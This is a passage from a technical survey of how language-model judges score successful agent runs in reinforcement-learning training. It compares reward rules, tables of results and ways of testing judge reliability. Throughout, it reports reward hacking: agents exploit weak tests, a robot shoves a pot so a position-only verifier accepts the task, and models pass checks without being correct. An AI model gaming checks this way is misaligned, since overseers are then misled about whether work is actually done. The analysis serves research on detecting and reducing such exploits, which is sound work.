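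Experiments outside agent training support this choice. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) found that a model improved faster and reached higher rewards without the division. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) found that removing it also improved results when rewards were fine-grained and noisy, but made little difference when they were sparse and noise-free. For agents, *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that the noise in the normalized update has a lower bound that grows as the variance of a group's rewards shrinks.

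Random errors tend to average out over many groups, but a consistent preference does not. If a judge always gives an extra 0.01 to runs that end with a long summary, dividing by the standard deviation can turn that into a strong, steady push towards long summaries.

### Normalizing quality among the passes

Tan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *PAPO*, compared several of these rules on mathematics. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model, and a language-model judge with access to a reference solution scored its reasoning as 0, 0.5 or 1. These are the best scores on OlympiadBench, a set of 674 competition problems:

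| Reward | Best score |
|---|---|
| Final answer only | 46.3% |
| Process score only | 44.0%, later falling to 2.4% |
| Final answer × process score | 46.7% |
| PAPO | 51.3% |

The third row is the multiplication rule, and it barely improved on checking the answer. PAPO keeps the two signals apart for longer. It calculates one advantage from the pass-or-fail rewards of the whole group and another from the process scores of the passing runs alone, then adds them:

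$$A_i = \frac{v_i - \text{mean}(v)}{\text{std}(v)} + \begin{cases}\dfrac{q_i - \text{mean}_{\text{pass}}(q)}{\text{std}_{\text{pass}}(q)} & \text{if run } i \text{ passed}\\[2ex] 0 & \text{if it failed}\end{cases}$$

The second part is also zero when fewer than two runs pass or all the passing runs get the same score. In the group of four above, the clean passes would get +1.28, the lucky pass −0.84 and the failure −1.73.

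By Tan and colleagues' formulas, PAPO's lead over multiplication has to come from groups with both passing and failing runs. If three passes score 1, 1 and 0.5 and the fourth run fails, the gap in advantage between the best and worst passes is 1.21 under multiplication and 2.12 under PAPO. When every run passes, the two methods give identical results, because *v* × *q* equals *q* and the passing runs are the whole group. Tan and colleagues say that multiplication falls short partly because all-correct groups with similar scores still produce almost no advantage, but this is equally true of PAPO and so can't explain its lead.

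PAPO magnifies small score differences in mixed groups as well as in all-pass ones, so scores of 0.90, 0.90 and 0.89 would produce exactly the same advantages as 0.90, 0.90 and 0.20. This problem is largely hidden in the experiment because a judge with only three possible scores will usually give near-equal solutions the same one. The problem would be more likely to appear with a finer scale.

### Prism-GRPO

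*Prism-GRPO* (Deng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough test of separate bands, though it trains robots in simulation rather than software agents. With λ = 0.2, failures earn between 0 and 0.2 and successes between 1 and 1.2. In the main experiments, the process score comes from simulator measurements, not from a language model. It depends on the largest force the robot applied to anything other than the object it was supposed to handle.

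Deng and colleagues subtract the average reward of the other runs in the group. They do not divide by the standard deviation, because, as explained above, this would cancel λ when all runs have the same outcome. Restoring the division made learning less stable and the gains smaller and less consistent.

They prove two things about the method. The first is that under dynamic sampling, which discards tied groups, Prism-GRPO never needs more runs on average than the binary reward to obtain a usable group. Because the bands never overlap, a group with both successes and failures can't tie, and a group whose runs all succeed or all fail ties only if all its process scores do. For a task that the robot solves 90% of the time, the binary reward needs 1.76 times as many runs as Prism-GRPO with groups of eight, assuming the process scores never tie.

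The second result is that each update, to a first approximation, improves both success and quality. This holds only if small changes to the model that improve quality don't lower the success rate. Deng and colleagues assume this, because checking it in a full model would take a lot of computation. They do show that successful runs tended to have gentler contacts than failed runs from the same starting position, which makes sense for a robot, because knocking things over often spoils the task. The assumption may not hold for a coding rubric. For example, a rubric that rewards short runs could discourage the extra search needed to fix a hard bug.

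On four tasks, Prism-GRPO reached the best success rate of the binary method with 22–56% fewer runs. Changing λ showed the value of keeping the bands apart:

| Runs saved | λ = 0.2 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.9 | λ = 1 | λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifting a pot | 56% | 49% | 45% | 25% | 53% |
| Moving a can beside a pot | 41% | 48% | 41% | 3% | Never reached the target |

These savings are for matching a success rate that discounts runs with many unintended contacts. Results were steady when λ was below 1. At λ = 1, a failure of perfect quality ties with a success of the worst quality, and at λ = 2 many failures can outrank successes.

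Some of the benefit may come from breaking ties. When Deng and colleagues replaced the process score with a random number, the can task still needed 24% fewer runs at λ = 0.2 and 33% fewer at λ = 0.5, though the quality of the runs hardly improved. On the pot task, random scores never reached the target. They conclude that random scores help early but unreliably. An experiment that adds a judge to the reward should include a random-score control. Without it, researchers could credit the judge with a gain that any varied number would have produced.

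Much of the saving also comes from failed runs. In the pot task, the binary method discarded 70% of its earliest batches, when most runs fail. The clearest evidence about ranking successes comes from the can task. The robot was told to lift a can and place it beside a pot, but the verifier checked only where the objects ended up, so the robot could shove the pot towards the can instead. Across five training runs, the share of such cheats ranged from 0.7% to 7.0% with the binary reward and from 0.6% to 1.3% with Prism-GRPO, so the process score reduced an exploit that the verifier missed. On a real robot, the cheat appeared in one of 25 trials with the binary reward and none with Prism-GRPO, too few cases to show a difference between the methods.

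One variant did use a model as the judge: Qwen3-VL, which processes images as well as text. It used eight frames from each run to classify whether the robot had hit anything it shouldn't have. It was right on 142 of 148 clean runs but only 60 of 108 runs with a collision. This variant still saved runs, but fewer than the two that used the simulator's contact records.

A reward can put successes and failures in different bands even when the judgments of success and quality overlap. *SWE-RM* (2025) trains a coding agent with a reward of 1 + *q* for a resolved issue, *q* for an unresolved one and *q* − 0.5 for an unfinished run, where *q* is the score from a language model trained to predict whether a run resolved the issue. The bands for resolved and unresolved issues touch at 1, so a failure with a perfect score ties with a pass that scores 0. The agent solved 54.8% of SWE-bench Verified,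 compared with 51.8% when it trained on tests alone. For a run that passed, however, *q* measures how much the run looks like a success, which may differ from how good the method was.

### Failed runs with a positive advantage

When every run in a group fails, the bands reward the best of the failures. Deng and colleagues consider this a useful signal from data that the binary reward would waste. In *CoRPO*, Garg, Zhang and colleagues (2025) consider it a fault of combining GRPO with graded rewards.

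A model was trained to compare two answers and rate its confidence in each. Fixed rules gave it a reward of 1 or 0.5 for rating the correct answer higher, and −1 or −2 otherwise. In one run, the model rated the wrong answer higher and earned −1. The mean reward in its group of runs was −1.125, so the failed run got an advantage of +0.125 and training made it more likely. In one early training batch, 18% of all runs were failures with a positive advantage.

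CoRPO's remedy is to stop the baseline from falling below the lowest reward that counts as correct:

$$A_i = R_i - \max\big(R_{\text{min correct}},\ \text{mean}(R)\big)$$

With that minimum set at 0, the failed run gets −1 − 0 = −1. Once the group mean rises above the minimum, the formula is the same as GRPO without the division, and correct runs are compared with each other on quality.

The measured effect was small. After training on coding problems, the CoRPO model averaged 65.5% on new coding problems and 61.7% on mathematics, compared with 67.1% and 60.2% for GRPO. After training on mathematics, it was 1.5 points behind GRPO on mathematics and 0.2 points ahead on coding. Garg and colleagues interpret these results as better generalization. The pattern fits that interpretation, but repeated training runs are needed to confirm differences this small.

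The remedy is unnecessary with a correctness gate. If failures earn 0 and no reward is negative, a failure can't score above the group mean. With bands, a trainer could set CoRPO's minimum baseline to 1, the lowest reward for a pass. A failed run with a process score of 0.9 and λ = 0.5 would then have an advantage of at best 0.45 − 1 = −0.55. The advantages in the worked group wouldn't change, because its mean is already 1.0.

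Reinforcing the best failures makes sense if their quality predicts success, as gentle contact did for the robots. It makes less sense for a failed coding run that scores high because the agent explained itself well, or for most failures scored by a judge that nobody has tested on failed runs.

### Requiring both to accept

Under a veto, a run counts as a success only if the verifier and the judge both accept it. In the group of four, with a judge threshold of 0.5, the rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0. The lucky pass gets an advantage of −0.5, the same as the failure. Of the four reward rules, the veto treats the lucky pass most harshly, but it keeps the reward binary, so small differences between scores matter only near the threshold. If all the runs pass the verifier and clear the threshold, their rewards are equal and the group again provides no training signal.

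Requiring both the verifier and the judge to accept a run can let fewer bad runs through, but how many fewer depends on how often the judge accepts bad runs that the verifier has already accepted. Suppose the verifier accepts 10% of bad runs and the judge accepts 20%. If their errors are independent, only 0.10 × 0.20 = 2% of bad runs get past both. But the 20% is the judge's error rate over all bad runs, many of which are easy to reject, so its error rate on those the verifier accepted may be higher.

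Budianu and Bejar, in *MaxRL with Imperfect Reward Signals on Countdown*, a student project at Stanford in 2026, give a formula for this. If the false-pass rates are *p* for the verifier and *r* for the judge, and ρ measures how far the judge shares the verifier's errors, the combined rate is

$$\rho p + (1-\rho)\,p\,r$$

With the rates above, it is 2% when ρ = 0, 6% when ρ = 0.5 and 10% when ρ = 1, where the judge adds nothing.

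In coding, the judge and the verifier are likely to share errors. A subtle defect is hard for both a test writer and a judge to notice. If the instructions leave out a requirement, as in the Django password task, both may overlook it. A judge that reads the action log sees the agent's tests pass and may take that as proof that the code is correct. A judge from the same model family as the agent may also misread the task in the same way.

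Budianu and Bejar tested the idea on a number puzzle. They took answers that a small model had already written and flipped 10% of the verifier's labels at random. In MaxRL, a training method that gives extra weight to rare successes, 30.8% of the weight went to wrong answers labelled correct. Adding a real language-model judge reduced this to 12.4%, although the judge accepted about 25% of wrong answers, far more than the 10% assumed in their simulations. The experiment favors the veto because flipping labels at random made the verifier's errors independent of the judge's. They also didn't use the judge during training.

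Training can change the error rates too. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) started GRPO from a model that already exploited weak tests in more than half of its accepted answers. During training, the share of answers that passed the tests rose from 69.5% to 99.4%, while the share that were correct fell from 30.5% to 2.2%. A false-pass rate measured before training would have been badly out of date by the end, and a judge's false-pass rate could become outdated in the same way.

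The veto also rejects any good run that either the verifier or the judge rejects by mistake. If the verifier wrongly rejects 5% of good runs, the judge wrongly rejects 15%, and their errors are independent, the veto rejects about 19% of good runs. The veto makes the most sense when false passes are common and good runs are plentiful.

### Filtering passing runs before fine-tuning

A trainer can also use the judge to select examples for imitation instead of using it in reinforcement learning. The agent attempts many tasks, the trainer keeps the runs that passed the verifier and that the judge scored above a threshold, and the model learns to imitate them. The trainer leaves lucky passes out of the examples but doesn't penalize the model for them.

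The judge's mistakes do less harm when flagged runs are removed from training than when the reward is multiplied by the judge's score. Suppose 100 of 1,000 passing runs are lucky, and the judge catches 80% of those but also flags 10% of the 900 clean ones. It removes 80 lucky runs and 90 clean ones, so most of its objections are wrong. But only 20 of the remaining 830 runs are lucky, which is 2.4% instead of 10%. Training loses the 90 clean runs, whereas under multiplication their low scores could have led training to discourage sound work.

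Discarding successful runs does more harm if they are the only passes on hard tasks. Budianu and Bejar saw a similar problem with a different filter, which they used during reinforcement learning. It dropped the successful answer the model had considered least likely, on the theory that such answers were probably mislabelled. With 10% of labels wrong, the filter raised the model's success rate on a single attempt from 42% to 47%, but lowered the chance of at least one success in 32 attempts from 76% to 70%. They attribute the drop to the filter removing genuine but rare successes. Each figure comes from a single training run.

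A trainer can reduce that risk by keeping the best few passes on each task instead of applying one threshold to all tasks. Even then, a run with a low score may still be a useful training example. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, late solutions that the judge had marked as flawed still worked well as training data for fresh models. Before discarding such runs, a trainer could fine-tune one model with them and another without, and compare the two on new tasks.

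## What training on judged quality has achieved

Several studies have trained agents or reasoning models on a language model's grades of successful runs and report better results than training on the outcome alone. But most of them changed more than the reward. Some gave the judge a human reference or the correct solution, and others graded failed runs too or trained in several stages. Experiments in which researchers removed one part of the method and trained again give the best evidence of what the judge itself contributed.

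### Searching images with a human reference

Some questions about an image depend on a detail too small to make out in the full picture, such as the lettering on a distant sign. A visual search agent crops and enlarges part of the image, examines the result, and then crops again or answers. It may reach the correct answer by finding and reading the sign, or by enlarging a patch of water and guessing. In *HaPRL*, Chen, Niu and colleagues (2026) aimed to reward the agent more for reading the sign than for guessing.

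They began by recording how a person searches. One annotator answered 1,104 questions in a browser that logged pointer movements and zooms, which took about 27.6 hours. The researchers condensed each log into a short text, or trace, that lists the regions the annotator inspected and what each one revealed, including dead ends. Training then works as follows:

1. The agent attempts a question eight times, with at most six rounds of cropping per attempt.
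2. A language model compares each answer with the known one and accepts or rejects it.
3. For each accepted answer, a process judge reads the agent's run alongside the human trace and scores it from 0 to 1 on five criteria.
4. The weighted average of the five scores becomes the run's reward. Rejected answers earn nothing, so this is multiplication by a correctness gate.

| Criterion | Weight for general searches | Weight for reading text |
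|---|---|---|
| Looks for what the question asks about | 20% | 15% |
| Obtains views that support the answer | 30% | 40% |
| Learns something new from each crop | 25% | 20% |
| Makes valid crops of a sensible size | 15% | 15% |
| Reasons briefly and from what is visible | 10% | 10% |

The judge uses the trace to see where the evidence is and how much searching the question requires. The agent never sees the trace and doesn't have to follow the annotator's path.

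Chen and colleagues tested four models on six sets of questions. Each model first learned to use the crop tool by imitating recorded searches, then trained with either the outcome-only reward or HaPRL. These are the average accuracies:

| Model | Original model, no cropping | After imitation | Outcome-only training | HaPRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 40.07% | 31.36% | 33.98% | 44.26% |
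| Qwen3-VL-8B | 43.02% | 35.61% | 44.30% | 50.42% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-4B | 40.17% | 37.17% | 42.95% | 45.43% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B | 42.07% | 38.88% | 41.46% | 47.80% |

HaPRL did better than outcome-only training on every set of questions for every model, which is unlikely to be chance. But much of its 10.28-point lead on Qwen3-VL-4B came from the model's poor starting point. The imitation stage had lowered that model's score by almost nine points, and outcome-only training left it worse than when it answered without searching. With a gentler imitation stage that barely lowered the score, outcome-only training reached 43.15% and HaPRL 49.02%, a lead of 5.87 points.

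### Whether outcome-only training made the search worse

Chen and colleagues also argue that outcome-only training lowers the quality of the search. On the hardest set of questions, it raised Qwen3-VL-4B's accuracy from 6.60% to 8.49%, but the average process score of the correct answers fell from 71.54 to 65.56. HaPRL raised accuracy to 20.75% and the process score to 75.28.

These process scores probably rest on very few answers. The paper doesn't give the size of the hardest set, but 14 of the 16 accuracies in its main comparison match a whole number of correct answers out of 106. The other two, both for HaPRL, are hard to explain, because the agent attempted each question only once. If the set has 106 questions, the agent answered seven correctly before outcome-only training and nine afterwards. Two new answers with process scores of about 45 would explain the whole fall, even if the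 agent searched just as well as before on the other seven. Across all six sets, the average process score hardly changed, from 81.99 to 82.08. Outcome-only training did not improve the search, but there is little evidence that it made the search worse.

HaPRL raised that average to 84.77, but the judge may have been biased toward it. Chen and colleagues name only one process judge, Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B, so the test runs were apparently scored by the same model that the agent had been trained to get high scores from. They also collected human traces only for training questions, so the judge presumably scored the test runs without the kind of reference it had used in training.

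The same model decided which answers were correct in training and testing. An agent could learn to phrase wrong answers so that the model accepts them. But both methods used its judgments in training, so the comparison of accuracies is more trustworthy than the comparison of process scores.

### What the judge could do without the trace

The most useful experiment in *HaPRL* replaces the human trace with cheaper references. All of these agents started from the same Qwen3-VL-4B checkpoint and trained on the same questions:

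| Basis of the process score | Process judge? | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (outcome only) | No | 33.98% |
| A bonus for each crop of a new region | No | 35.72% |
| The five criteria alone | Yes | 36.41% |
| How much of the region with the evidence the crops covered | No | 38.61% |
| A search path written by a model that knew the answer | Yes | 39.85% |
| The human trace | Yes | 44.26% |
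| A human trace for a different question | Yes | 28.63% |

Compared with outcome-only training, adding the judge with only its five criteria improved results by 2.43 points, and adding a fixed rule that checked whether the agent had looked in the right place improved them by 4.63 points. The rule requires someone to draw a box around the evidence for each question, which takes about ten seconds per question, or roughly three hours for the whole set.

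The judge may do poorly alone because it receives the original image and the agent's run as text, but not the enlarged crops. If it can't make out the lettering on the sign, it has to rely on the agent's account of what the crop showed. A trace with the sign's location and text lets the judge check that account.

The judge depends heavily on its reference. Training with the mismatched traces left the agent 2.73 points below its starting accuracy. Chen and colleagues suggest that the agent learned searches suited to other images. Low scores for sound searches could also be enough to explain the drop, because under multiplication a correct answer with a low enough score gets a negative advantage. Smaller errors did less damage. Altering 10% of the recorded pauses and pointer movements lowered accuracy by 2.52 points.

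The human trace itself added 7.85 points, about three quarters of HaPRL's lead. It isn't clear that a language model was needed to read the trace. A program could compare the order of the agent's crops with the order in the trace, but Chen and colleagues didn't test one.

Another experiment suggests that the judge may be needed only early in training. One agent first trained on 400 questions with HaPRL, while another used the outcome-only reward. Both then trained on 600 more questions with the outcome-only reward. In the second stage, the HaPRL agent improved from 36.63% to 42.76%, and the other from 32.63% to 33.54%. Three repetitions gave similar results, with average gains of 5.83 points for the HaPRL agent and 0.88 for the other.

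One of the starting figures may be wrong, however. The HaPRL agent had trained for one pass through its 400 questions, yet on five of the six test sets, its accuracy and that of an agent trained for three passes are identical to two decimal places. On the sixth, the two differ by exactly four points (44.12% and 48.12%). Different amounts of training would hardly ever produce such a match, so one set of results was probably copied from the other. If the higher figure is right, the second-stage gain was 5.46 points instead of 6.13, still far more than the outcome-only agent gained.

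### Labelling the steps of a correct solution

In SCOPE-RL, the model writes out solutions to mathematics problems and uses no tools. The judge comes in only after the stage that gives partial credit for sub-questions. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini split each correct solution into steps and give every step one of five labels:

| Label | Meaning | Penalty weight λ |
|---|---|---|
| Useful | Advances the solution, for example by choosing a strategy | None |
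| Mechanical | Correct but routine, such as expanding a bracket | 0.05 |
| Redundant | Repeats something already established | 0.20 |
| Reversion | Needlessly doubts or abandons a correct step | 0.25 |
| Error | Contains a mistake, even if the final answer is right | 0.40 |

If *u* is the share of useful steps, *r* the share of steps with each of the other labels and *N* the number of steps, a correct solution earns

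$$Q = u \times \prod_{k}(1-\lambda_k r_k) \times \frac{1}{1+0.5\ln(N+1)}$$

An incorrect solution earns 0. The last factor rewards solutions with fewer steps.

A ten-step solution with seven useful steps, two mechanical ones and one redundant one earns 0.7 × 0.97 × 0.45, or about 0.31. A twenty-step solution with the same seven useful steps, four mechanical ones, eight redundant ones and one reversion earns about 0.12. The formula therefore penalizes waste heavily, but it penalizes luck much less. If the redundant step in the ten-step solution were a mathematical error instead, the reward would fall only from 0.309 to 0.303.

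Most of SCOPE-RL's gain in accuracy came before the judge was involved. After training on the DAPO-Math problems, the full method averaged 66.35%, compared with 55.80% for GRPO with an outcome-only reward, but the partial-credit stage alone had already reached 65.86%. The judged stage had these effects:

| Training set-up | Accuracy before and after | Tokens per solution before and after |
|---|---|---|
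| Qwen3-8B, DAPO-Math | 65.86% → 66.35% | 6,948 → 5,815 |
| Qwen3-8B, Big-Math | 62.36% → 64.79% | 6,245 → 5,994 |
| Qwen3-8B, DAPO-Math, with GSPO (a variant of GRPO) | 66.04% → 66.93% | 7,460 → 5,836 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, DAPO-Math | 30.39% → 32.06% | 9,367 → 7,852 |

The 0.49-point gain in the top row is too small to mean much. It amounts to three more correct answers on 198 science questions, two more in 240 attempts at AIME 2024 and one fewer in 240 attempts at AIME 2025, with almost no change on a fourth test. But accuracy rose in all four set-ups, so the judged stage doesn't seem to reduce accuracy for the sake of brevity. The share of useful steps also rose in all four, by three to five points. Liu and colleagues measured that share with a different model, Gemini 3 Flash, which makes this result more convincing than HaPRL's process scores.

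They also tried several alternatives to the judged stage, all starting from the DAPO-Math checkpoint in the top row:

| Change to the checkpoint | Accuracy | Useful steps | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.86% | 60.73% | 6,948 |
| Full judged stage | 66.35% | 64.52% | 5,815 |
| Judge gives one score for the whole solution | 63.98% | 64.14% | 7,277 |
| Step labels without the length factor | 63.33% | 62.37% | 7,882 |
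| Penalty for overlong solutions instead of the judge | 59.81% | 58.97% | 6,424 |
| Instruction to be concise, with no further training | 62.53% | 58.69% | 4,115 |

Only combining the judge's step labels with the length factor shortened solutions without losing accuracy. The length penalty alone lowered accuracy by six points. The step labels without the length factor made solutions longer than before, though this stage also doubled the maximum solution length in training, which may have contributed.

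Liu and colleagues credit the step labels for the advantage over a single score, but it is unclear from the paper whether the single-score version they tested had a separate length factor. If it didn't, the fair comparison is with the step-label version that also lacked one, and the single score did slightly better than that version on accuracy, useful steps and length.

The most important missing comparison is continued training from the same checkpoint with a plain outcome reward. Every alternative that was trained lost accuracy, so outcome-only training might have lost some too, in which case the judge contributed more than half a point. But if outcome-only training would have gained more than half a point, the judge made training less effective.

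Shorter and more uniform solutions may also mean that the model solves fewer problems when given many attempts. With 128 attempts at each of the 15 problems in the first AIME 2025 paper, the model solved 14 at least once before the judged stage and 12 after it. The model trained with outcome-only GRPO solved 13. On the second paper, the judged stage reduced the number from 14 to 13, and on AIME 2024 it made no difference. A loss of one or two problems could be chance, or the judge may have discouraged unusual solutions that occasionally work. Liu and colleagues recommend the earlier checkpoint to anyone who plans to sample many solutions.

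Three mathematicians compared 200 pairs of correct solutions, one from SCOPE-RL and one from outcome-only GRPO. In 141 pairs, a majority of the mathematicians preferred SCOPE-RL's solution overall. Its lead was largest on conciseness (144 pairs) and smallest on logical coherence (119). The SCOPE-RL model had been through both stages of training, so some of this preference may be due to the partial-credit stage, which had already raised the share of useful steps from 56.79% to 60.73%.

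### A rubric reward for fixing software

*SWE-TRACE* (Han, Xie and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test of a judged reward for software agents. A language model writes a rubric for each bug, covering which files and functions matter, what kind of edit to make, whether the agent should avoid repeated checks, and how many steps are reasonable. The researchers trained a second model to read the completed run and score it from 0 to 1.

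This scorer learned from pairs of runs. In some pairs, one run passed the tests and the other failed. In others, both runs were plausible, and another language model, MiniMax 2.5, had judged one to have the better process. The scorer therefore learned partly to recognize good work and partly to predict whether a run passes. When it ranks two runs that both passed, it isn't clear whether the ranking reflects the quality of the work or a prediction about passing.

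The reward keeps passes and failures in separate bands. A failed run earns (1 − γ)*s* and a passing run earns γ + (1 − γ)*s*, with γ between ½ and 1. This is a rescaled version of the band rule with λ = (1 − γ)/γ. Han and colleagues also divide by the group's standard deviation, which can magnify small differences in *s* when every run passes.

They trained two models from the same starting checkpoints with either the test result alone or the full reward, then measured how many issues in SWE-bench Verified each one fixed:

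| Model | Before reinforcement learning | Tests only | Tests and rubric score | Tokens per issue, tests only → with rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 37.8% | 36.2% | 38.9% | 29,800 → 26,800 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 59.2% | 61.1% | 63.5% | 30,600 → 27,600 |

The rubric raised the smaller model's score by 2.7 points and the larger model's by 2.4. Each gain is about a dozen of the benchmark's 500 tasks, which could be chance in a single test, but both models improved by similar amounts and used about 10% fewer tokens.

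This comparison isolates the effect of the reward, but not the effect of judging successful runs. The reward also gives failed runs partial credit, which could account for much of the gain. The reduction in token use may not require a judge either, because a program can count steps and repeated commands.

An earlier stage of SWE-TRACE supports that suspicion. Han and colleagues prepared example runs for imitation by having a teacher model propose several actions at each step. They scored each action on whether it improved the test results or moved towards the hidden fix, with deductions for tokens and repetition, and kept the best. Imitating these runs instead of ordinary successful ones cut total tokens by 21.5% for the smaller model and 29.3% for the larger one, and raised the share of issues fixed by 4.2 and 2.8 points. These token reductions are larger than the rubric reward's, though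 the scoring depended on knowing where the fix was.

### Choosing actions while collecting examples

In *Beyond Verifiable Rewards*, Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026) used a judge before a run was complete, rather than to score whole runs. Their judge is a generative reward model, a language model that writes out an assessment before giving its verdict. The agent learns by imitating good examples that the judge helps to produce, not by reinforcement.

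At each step, the agent proposes three or five possible actions. The judge scores them from 0 to 4 on four equally weighted criteria: following a sensible workflow, gaining information, making strategic progress and avoiding errors. The agent carries out the best action and the process repeats. In another version, the judge compares stretches of five or seven actions, including their results. Either way, the researchers keep the finished run only if it passes the tests. They fine-tuned a 36-billion-parameter model on 500 such runs and tested it on SWE-bench Verified:

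| Examples for fine-tuning | Issues fixed | Runs with an avoidable error | Average turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passing runs, no judge | 36.6% | 32.7% | 35.2 |
| Judge chooses among 3 actions | 39.3% | 31.3% | 34.3 |
| Judge chooses among 5 actions | 42.6% | 27.8% | 32.0 |
| Judge chooses among 3 stretches of 5 actions | 40.5% | 27.4% | 33.8 |

The model had fixed 28.0% before fine-tuning. Avoidable errors include opening a file that doesn't exist and trying to replace text that isn't there. An agent can usually recover from these, so a test of the final patch doesn't measure them.

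The judge had a large advantage, however, because its instructions included the correct patch, so it could see which file needed editing and favor any action that led there. With five candidates per step, the agent also had far more chances to find a good action than in runs collected without a judge. Huang and colleagues didn't test a judge that lacked the patch, nor did they test picking candidates at random, so their results show that guided runs make better examples but not how much of the guidance came from the rubric.

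The judge's access to the correct patch also complicates Huang and colleagues' most striking result. They repeated the experiment with a stronger agent, which initially fixed 48.0% of the issues, while the judge fixed only 43% when working as an agent. Fine-tuning on runs chosen by the judge raised the stronger agent's score to 50.6%, while fine-tuning on ordinary passing runs lowered it to 46.8%. They conclude that a judge needs only to recognize good work, not produce it. That is plausible, but recognizing a step towards a fix is much easier when the judge already has the fix. The stronger agent also made avoidable errors about as often with either set of examples (15.8% of runs with the judge's choices, 15.4% with ordinary passing runs), although it took three fewer turns on average with the judge's choices.

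### Measuring quality without a judge

Some of what these judges look for is easy to count. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Outcome Feedback*, calculate process quality from the length of the run, the number of invalid actions, repeated loops of actions and the position of the first error. No language model grades the run. With *v* = 1 for success and 0 for failure, and *PQ* for process quality, their trajectory quality loss is

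$$L = (1-v) + (1-PQ)$$

A lower loss is better.

The measure controls a store of written lessons. It doesn't train the model in the usual sense, because the model's parameters never change. The agent attempts each task several times with lessons from the store and several times without them. If the runs with lessons have a lower loss, those lessons become more likely to appear in future tasks. A language model writes new lessons from selected runs, including successful but inefficient ones.

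Zhang and colleagues tested the method on simulated household chores, online shopping and science experiments. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the average success rate was 58.20% without stored experience, 80.83% with MemRL (the best earlier method) and 85.33% with their method. With Qwen3.5-Flash, the rates were 57.27%, 76.41% and 84.96%.

MemRL also learns which experiences are worth reusing, but it stores complete runs. Zhang and colleagues' method differs in what it stores, how it tests each lesson and how it measures quality, so its lead over MemRL can't be attributed to the quality measure alone. The experiment also didn't include a version with a language-model judge. It shows that a useful system can run on simple measurements, but not whether a judge would have improved it.

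Simple measurements also work unusually well in these environments, because invalid actions are easy to detect. Fixed rules are less reliable for software tasks. AgentLens, for example, gave low scores to some sound fixes.

### The judge's own contribution

The gains most plausibly due to a judge's reading of the run are small. HaPRL's judge added 2.43 points without a reference, and SWE-TRACE's rubric score added 2.4 to 2.7 points, which includes the effect of grading failed runs. SCOPE-RL's judged stage added 0.5 to 2.4 points, but no one knows how much the same amount of outcome-only training would have added. The tasks differ too much to average these figures, but none is close to the ten-point leads that HaPRL and SCOPE-RL report for their complete methods.

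Gains were larger when researchers supplied information the agent didn't have, such as a record of a human search or the answers to sub-questions. HaPRL's 27.6 hours of annotation improved accuracy more than three times as much as the judge alone did. A trainer with a limited budget should probably spend it on references before paying for a stronger judge. A trainer who can't afford that much annotation could start with a cheap reference and a fixed rule, then check whether a judge improves on them.

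The evidence that judges reduce waste is more consistent than the evidence that they improve accuracy. Solutions or runs became shorter in SCOPE-RL, SWE-TRACE and Huang and colleagues' experiments. But SCOPE-RL needed an explicit length factor to achieve this, and SWE-TRACE's rubric included a step budget, so much of the reduction is due to rewards based on length. A simple length penalty failed in SCOPE-RL, which suggests that the judge's role may be to keep the pressure to be brief from damaging the work.

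None of these studies replaced the judge's scores with random ones, although Deng and colleagues found in their robot experiments that random scores could speed up training by breaking ties. None used the judge only in all-pass groups, where the case for grading successes is strongest. HaPRL and SCOPE-RL give process scores only to passing runs, but in mixed groups those scores also change how strongly training favors passes over failures. A cleaner experiment would keep the binary reward in mixed groups and compare no reward, random scores and the judge's scores in all-pass groups. If the judge can tell better successes from worse ones, its scores should beat the random ones.

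## How to test whether a judge is reliable

Before using a judge as a reward, a trainer can check whether it can tell better successes from worse ones. To do this, the trainer compares the judge's scores with ratings from people who have read the same runs. Most published tests check whether the judge can tell a success from a failure, which is easier.

### Why telling passes from failures isn't enough

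A judge that gives 0.9 to every run that passed and 0.1 to every run that failed separates the two groups perfectly, with an AUROC of 1, but it can't rank one passing run above another. A real judge could plausibly score this way, because the agent's own test results in the log often reveal the outcome, and they look the same after a careful fix as after a lucky one.

An imperfect judge may rank passing runs only by how much they look like successes. It could then rank an agent that went straight to the right line because it remembered the published fix above one that searched for the cause.

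A judge tested against outcome labels can be marked wrong for rejecting a run that succeeded by luck. *Let's Think in Two Steps* (Andrade, Cha and colleagues, 2025) describes a shopping task in which an agent has to buy the cheapest product of a certain kind. The agent buys the first search result without comparing prices. The benchmark's script accepts the purchase, but a stricter judge rejects it because nothing in the run confirms that the product was the cheapest. The evaluation counts this rejection as an error.

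To test a judge of successful runs, a trainer needs human ratings of how the agent did the work, collected only on passing runs. The raters should know the field and preferably compare runs of the same task, as GRPO does. Pooling runs from different tasks can make the judge look better than it is. If hard tasks produce long, messy runs, and both the judge and the raters mark messy runs down, their scores will agree across tasks even if the judge can't rank two runs of the same task.

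### When most passes are sound

Clean and lucky passes are rarely equally common, which makes plain accuracy misleading. Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here *p*ₒ is the share of runs on which the judge and the raters agree, and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses each label. The statistic is 1 when agreement is perfect and 0 when it matches chance.

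Suppose 107 of 1,000 passing runs are lucky, the rate AgentLens reported. A judge that labels no run as lucky agrees with the raters on the other 893, so it is 89.3% accurate. But the agreement expected by chance, *p*ₑ, is also 0.893, so the judge's kappa is zero.

The judge in the earlier filtering example caught 80% of the lucky passes and wrongly flagged 10% of the others. Here, 49% of its flags would be correct. Its kappa is 0.55, but its accuracy is 88.9%, slightly lower than that of the judge that never objects. A trainer who compared the two on accuracy would therefore choose the judge that never objects, even though it catches no lucky passes.

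The same judge can seem much more or less reliable depending on the share of lucky passes. The first three rows of this table use lucky shares from AgentLens. Some of AgentLens's labels are doubtful, but the shares give a realistic range.

| Lucky share of passes | Accuracy of a judge that never objects | Accuracy of the 80%/10% judge | Its kappa | Share of its flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
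| 0.5% (Claude Opus 4.5) | 99.5% | 90.0% | 0.06 | 4% |
| 10.7% (all eight models) | 89.3% | 88.9% | 0.55 | 49% |
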